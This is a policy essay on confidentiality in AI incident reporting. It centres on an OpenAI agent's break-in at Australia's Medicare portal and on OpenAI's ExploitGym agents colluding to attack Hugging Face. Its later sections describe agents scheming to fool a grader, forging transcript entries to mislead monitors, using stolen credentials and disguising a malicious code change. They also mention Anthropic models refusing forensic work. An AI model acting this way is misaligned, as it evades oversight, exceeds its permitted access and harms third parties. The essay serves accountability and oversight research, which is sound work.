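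Much of the other information in confidential reports would do little harm if it leaked, including test scores for models already on sale, descriptions of how a developer ran its tests, and accounts of incidents after everyone affected has fixed the cause. Regulators can use this information to check most of a developer's claims about its testing. They need the dangerous details mainly to warn other developers who may have the same weakness.

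### What officials can do with a report

Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments. They reason that a company has already paid most of the cost of a confidential report once it is written, and that the benefit depends on whether the report reaches people who can act on it. An assessment might describe unexpectedly fast progress in automating AI research, or deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident. They consider such findings much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

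The restriction protects the assessments, since they could leak from any new recipient. But sending them to one federal testing body would add just one recipient, with considerable expertise. That seems better than sending them to dozens of agencies that could do nothing with them.

California's capacity is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen the network of organisations that can evaluate models, and to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues more bluntly that the law gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

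The receiving office mostly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes and must compete with AI companies for people who understand the reports. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined that office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

The European AI Office could use Article 78(5) of the AI Act to share what it receives with American officials. This would require a confidentiality agreement, which Arnold and Llerena think would be worth setting up for the benefit to American security. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, so it is unclear which American body would sign. Britain's AI Security Institute has more expertise than most regulators, but it is a research body, so it might also be unclear which British body would sign.

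### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then made the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

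Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) shows that the breach was public by 25 September.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
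| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
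| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator find out | 92 |
| By 25 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government, and then emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. The email described an unrepaired flaw and went unread for about 35 hours. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said attackers now exploit a flaw about 10 hours after someone detects it, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

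The government's internal communication was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident low impact and treated it as an ordinary software flaw. The AI Safety Institute, the body best able to ask why an AI agent had done this, learned of the incident nine days after the email. A minister's aide had suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so an announcement could hardly have helped anyone attack it, although staff were still checking logs and repairing code. Confidentiality can protect officials from embarrassment as well as the public from attackers, and outsiders cannot easily tell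 which it is doing.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is strong evidence for requiring developers to report, since the victim had noticed nothing in almost three months.

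The hearing also showed that companies had been free to decide whether to tell anyone about a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty. Sam Altman did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, and Kwon said Altman did not yet know of it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI's staff had considered the breach a technical matter and contacted technical staff. When another agent hacked the New South Wales government shortly before the hearing, OpenAI reported it within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

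California's law would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt, so the breach may not have met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. If it had, the 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and the law does not require that office to warn the victim or expressly provide for passing the report to a foreign government.

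On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised mandatory incident reports and an AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the review dealt with the government's own delays.

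### Ways to protect reports without burying them

The simplest way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would interfere with repairs, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. Many of the details are less dangerous by then. A short notice would have been enough to get the Medicare portal taken offline if it had told staff where to look. But a notice as brief as California's minimum may leave officials unable to judge how serious an incident is, so they need the power to ask for more.

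Officials could also read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices without taking copies, a condition Illinois will let companies impose on their auditors. A breach at the regulator would then expose only the officials' conclusions. The regulator would need enough skilled staff to make the visits. The company would control the evidence between visits, so it would have to keep an unaltered copy in case officials needed to see it again.

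Some material has to leave the company, for example when several agencies must examine the same weakness. The agencies can keep it in a secure room, on computers with no internet connection, and record who reads it. National security agencies already have such rooms, but many of these agencies also carry out hacking operations, including the Australian Signals Directorate, which helped Services Australia. A written ban on using developers' reports for attacks would help only if someone outside the agency could inspect its records.

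None of these measures gets a warning to the people who need it. The European rules require national teams to forward reports without delay and makers to notify affected users. A similar duty in Australia could have required Services Australia to alert the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute within a day. Arnold and Llerena also propose letting governments warn the public and vulnerable companies.

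Companies will report less if they expect their reports to lead to fines. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the Australian parliamentary committee's final report recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company for what they found. The rule would make reporting safer for an honest company, but a careless one might report quickly so that its admissions could not be used to penalise it. The rule's effect would depend largely on how easily investigators could find the same facts elsewhere.

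### A record that would show whether it works

A regulator could record when each report arrived, when a qualified person first read it, when somebody verified it, whom the regulator warned, and when they fixed the problem. In the Medicare case, nobody read the email for a day and a half, verification took five days, and the portal went offline a few hours later. Regulators could publish these times once the weakness no longer existed, without naming the company or describing the flaw.

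The office would also need to ask each recipient whether it already knew of the danger and what it changed because of the warning, since times alone would not show that a report made a difference. If most recipients had already heard from the developer, the confidential system would be adding risk with little benefit. Officials could test their procedures by filing a fictional report without telling staff, which would reveal an unmonitored inbox before a real report was missed.

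Leaks are harder to count, because a competent spy leaves no sign. A regulator could plant a fictional safeguard weakness in its files, with a different version for each agency that holds a copy. If someone tried one version on the developer's hosted model, the developer would see the attempt and could tell which agency's copy had leaked. But a thief might never use what he stole, so a year without attempts would not prove that the files were safe.

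Someone independent would have to check the record, because the office would be reporting on itself. Australians know what their officials did with OpenAI's email because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled it. In California, a legislative auditor could read a sample of the files in confidence and publish the times and outcomes. The state's first annual report, due from January 2027, will cover the incidents, but the law does not require it to include what officials did about them.

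## What outside reviewers lose when details are withheld

Outside reviewers need the details of AI developers' reports to check whether a test supports its conclusion, compare companies, look for errors, and press companies to fix any problems. A summary can omit details that reflect badly on whoever wrote it. If Australian officials had summarized the Medicare breach instead of releasing their emails, for example, they would probably have left out their own delays.

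Details can change the meaning of a score, as they do for ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22%) before the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. If the same share of tasks is impossible, OpenAI's models had found correct answers to at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution. Either the estimate is too high or some of the successes came from cheating.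 OpenAI's grader would not have detected cheating, because it checked only the flag. An outside reviewer who saw only the overall score would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

Outside reviewers can compare companies only if every company provides the same details. METR sent a long questionnaire about monitoring and internal AI use to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on evaluators who work inside companies, report that the answers contained information missing from the companies' public documents.

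### What the public knew about the Hugging Face breach in July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable "pre-release model", but did not say when the attack had happened, how the models had worked together or which of its controls had failed.

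Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). His company's business depends on openness, but people with no such interest also wanted more disclosure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected some of their requests. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asked for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a competitor, wanted a full transcript and asked whether the agent in charge had known what its helpers were doing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research listed 13 points to investigate, including whether the two models had colluded. Arnold and Llerena asked whether OpenAI had seen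 similar incidents before.

Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post the next day. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) found that each account contained facts missing from the other. Only OpenAI named the outside software that its agents had exploited. Hugging Face disclosed that it first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other security teams could use that detail immediately by keeping a model ready that would not refuse.

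Public attention also helped correct a mistake. After news outlets reported that the agents had entered the systems of Modal, a cloud company, Hugging Face amended its post to say that the agents had only used a badly protected program belonging to one of Modal's customers.

### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, and METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. Two METR employees and Greenblatt had visited OpenAI three times. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

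| Question from July | Answer by 26 August | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | METR, from transcripts |
| What were the agents told to do? | To use only the specified flaw, or fail the task | METR, from transcripts |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack | METR, from transcripts and messages |
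| Did they hide what they did? | Many looked for ways to fool an automated scorer, but few tried to deceive people | METR, from transcripts |
| Had there been earlier signs? | Yes, from May onwards | Only OpenAI |
| How long did detection take? | OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began | Only OpenAI |
| How did the behaviour arise? | OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training and that training had rewarded it | Only OpenAI |
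| Would the agents have done worse things? | No answer | Nobody |

The most damaging details for OpenAI came from its own technical report. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. OpenAI writes that the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The main attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

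OpenAI's first post said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August dates also show that the team did so six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after Hugging Face had told the public.

### Why the agents attacked

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how to trick a scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. In July OpenAI had said that they did it to obtain the test's solutions, and most commentators repeated this. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. They held back because the published paper about the test had led them to believe that the scorer would fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face that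 would show how it worked.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

The first account was partly right. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents most often joined to learn about the scorer, but that some were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for computers and passwords to share. In its August post, OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, but also says that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag because they were thinking about the grader.

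The difference matters to anyone who runs such tests because the two problems need different fixes. A developer worried about stolen answers would store them somewhere safer, which would not have stopped agents that already had them. To deal with agents that try to fool a scorer, a developer would have to remove impossible tasks, give agents an acceptable way to give up, and protect the records it uses to judge them. The agents had also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of them were small experiments, but companies rely on these transcripts to monitor their agents, and nothing in the July accounts indicated the problem.

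The transcripts also corrected an impression outsiders had formed in July. Forlini suggested that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating. This was a reasonable guess from Hugging Face's evidence, which included signs of caution, such as simulating destructive commands without running them. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers, while METR could read their reasoning. METR found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

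These findings came from access that OpenAI gave to three people. Public discussion of the July posts could not have produced them, though public questions may still have influenced what the investigators looked for. On 28 July, METR published a list of what an independent investigation should cover, as The Decoder reported. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched that list.

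Publishing the METR report then let outsiders examine the investigation. METR described the investigation's limits at length. Readers objected that the period was too short and that METR had used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of the material. METR had raised the second problem itself. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second look, another copy of the model suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

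### Why a developer's summary is not enough

OpenAI's July post left readers mistaken about the motive and unaware of the earlier warnings. A company can give such an impression without lying. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws partly on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways companies can keep evidence of risk from being useful. Companies can influence what research takes place, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust them, and avoid recognising a risk. The Hugging Face case has examples of all four, though they do not show that OpenAI intended any of them.

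Ezell and Bucknall call influence over research "information generation". METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network after 13 July. METR also could not question the main model, and OpenAI had also cut off its own researchers' access to it. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed. The test had contributed because so many of its tasks were impossible. This finding is useful, but it also shifts some responsibility to the people who designed the test.

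A summary can also accurately describe research that missed the danger. Charnock and colleagues mention a reward-seeking version of Claude in which Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment. However, the same model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Control over who sees the results, or "information visibility", affects what a company's own leaders know as well as what outside reviewers learn. The leaders who handled OpenAI's security incident in early July did not know about the message board, although a team had seen one in May. If they had written a public summary that week, they would have omitted the board in good faith. OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100, and it removed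 some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

The third category, "perceived information credibility", covers how people come to trust evidence. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and needs companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from admitting investigators affected some of its wording and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

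OpenAI's shorter August post has a timeline of 16 events that leaves out the alert of 27 June. Of OpenAI's two timelines, only the one in the full technical report shows that staff had connected the message board to ExploitGym two weeks before the main attack and let the run continue. The company published both documents on the same day, so it was not hiding the alert. But if the law had required only a summary, the alert might never have become public.

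Redaction rules mainly affect what outside reviewers can see, and they don't help when nobody has run the relevant tests. Ezell and Bucknall therefore also discuss moving risk assessments outside the company, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to run experiments.

### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

American law has restricted mandatory safety disclosures before, out of fear that they would help attackers. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 plants that held dangerous chemicals had to file risk plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1999. Each plan included estimates of how far a toxic cloud could spread in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had planned to put the plans online, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would help terrorists choose targets, which is an attention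 hazard in Bostrom's terms.

Congress responded with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the worst-case scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for a year while the government studied the dangers and benefits of publishing them. A rule issued in August 2000 put the scenarios in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors had to show identification. They could take notes but not make photocopies, and could see the scenarios for up to 10 plants a month, plus those near where they lived or worked.

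A resident could still find out about a nearby plant, but at 10 plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 scenarios. That made it very hard to see which plants had reduced a danger that similar plants still posed. National studies required better access or a lot of patience. In 2003, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, working with an EPA specialist, published an analysis of the plants' accidents and worst-case data. Three years later, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, surveyed plants that had filed plans and identified 284 that had switched to safer chemicals or processes, or moved.

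It is hard to say how many residents used the rooms, or whether the restrictions prevented an attack. But the rule separated looking up one place, which is mostly what residents need, from comparing thousands, which helps both terrorists and researchers. A website would have allowed both. Redactions in AI reports may also prevent useful comparisons, because the figures that let outsiders compare safeguards across companies could also help an attacker identify the weakest company.

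### Medical devices and the second database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld information mainly to save work. Medical device manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and the agency puts most of these reports in a public database. From the late 1990s, it let some manufacturers send brief summaries covering many incidents of well-known problems, which went into an internal database instead. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually.

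In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. The difference was especially large for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. The public database had fewer than 100 reports of stapler problems for 2016, while the internal one had nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records before choosing a stapler would have thought such failures were very rare.

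The FDA ended the programme that year and released records of about 5.7 million incidents. It also proposed stricter rules for some surgical staplers and adopted them in 2021. A report does not prove that a device caused an injury, and the number of reports is a poor guide to the failure rate unless one knows how often surgeons use the device. But the agency had held the stapler reports for years, and stricter rules followed only after a journalist had shown how many were not public.

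The public database was misleading because it looked complete. California's yearly report on AI incidents could mislead readers in the same way if the state leaves out sensitive cases without disclosing that it did. The state could avoid this by publishing the number of reports it received and the number it omitted, which would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

### Checks on what a developer removes

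The simplest check is to make the developer mark each redaction and give a reason, as the state laws do. For example, METR notes in its report that OpenAI removed some numbers to protect its intellectual property. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. They can notice patterns, such as a company citing trade secrets whenever it discusses failed safeguards. But they cannot tell whether the reasons are honest or what the company left out of the report from the start.

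An independent reviewer who reads the full text can judge the reasoning behind a report's conclusions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to material that Anthropic removed from the public versions. In its 2025 review of the first report, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but criticised parts of the argument. Readers of the redacted report could therefore learn whether a reviewer who had seen more found the conclusion convincing.

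The reader still has to trust the reviewer, and one reviewer will miss things that a large audience would notice. METR states at the front of its report on OpenAI that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That assurance covers only what METR wrote, not records it never saw or subjects the agreement excluded. METR's understanding changed a good deal as it saw more. For its first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third it received nearly 1,200, chosen because the agents had used the message board, and it revised its report substantially. A reviewer should therefore say who selected the evidence and how, as METR did.

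An expiry date on secrecy would eventually let everyone check the original. It suits details that become harmless after a repair, such as exactly how a monitor failed. If OpenAI had to publish the remaining excerpts of the agents' reasoning after a year, other researchers could test METR's account of the motive. By then, however, the company might have replaced the model several times. Some details, such as a method for making a pathogen, should never be published. Temporary secrecy can also lead to lasting restrictions, as the chemical-plant law's one-year exemption did. A date is more likely to hold if the developer has to persuade someone else to extend it.

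Evaluators also need the right to publish their disagreements. OpenAI's agreement with METR gave the company more control over the text than Charnock and colleagues recommend, although METR could say at the front of the report if it believed something important was missing. Such a statement would have warned readers without telling them what was missing.

Individual investigators can say more when they speak for themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the incident was a major warning and might be the last one. But an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to keep its objections mild, and readers cannot see the objections it left out. A legal right of access would weaken that reason, because a company could not respond to a critical report by refusing the next visit. Illinois will come closest to such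 a right when its yearly audits begin in 2028, but companies will still choose and pay their auditors.
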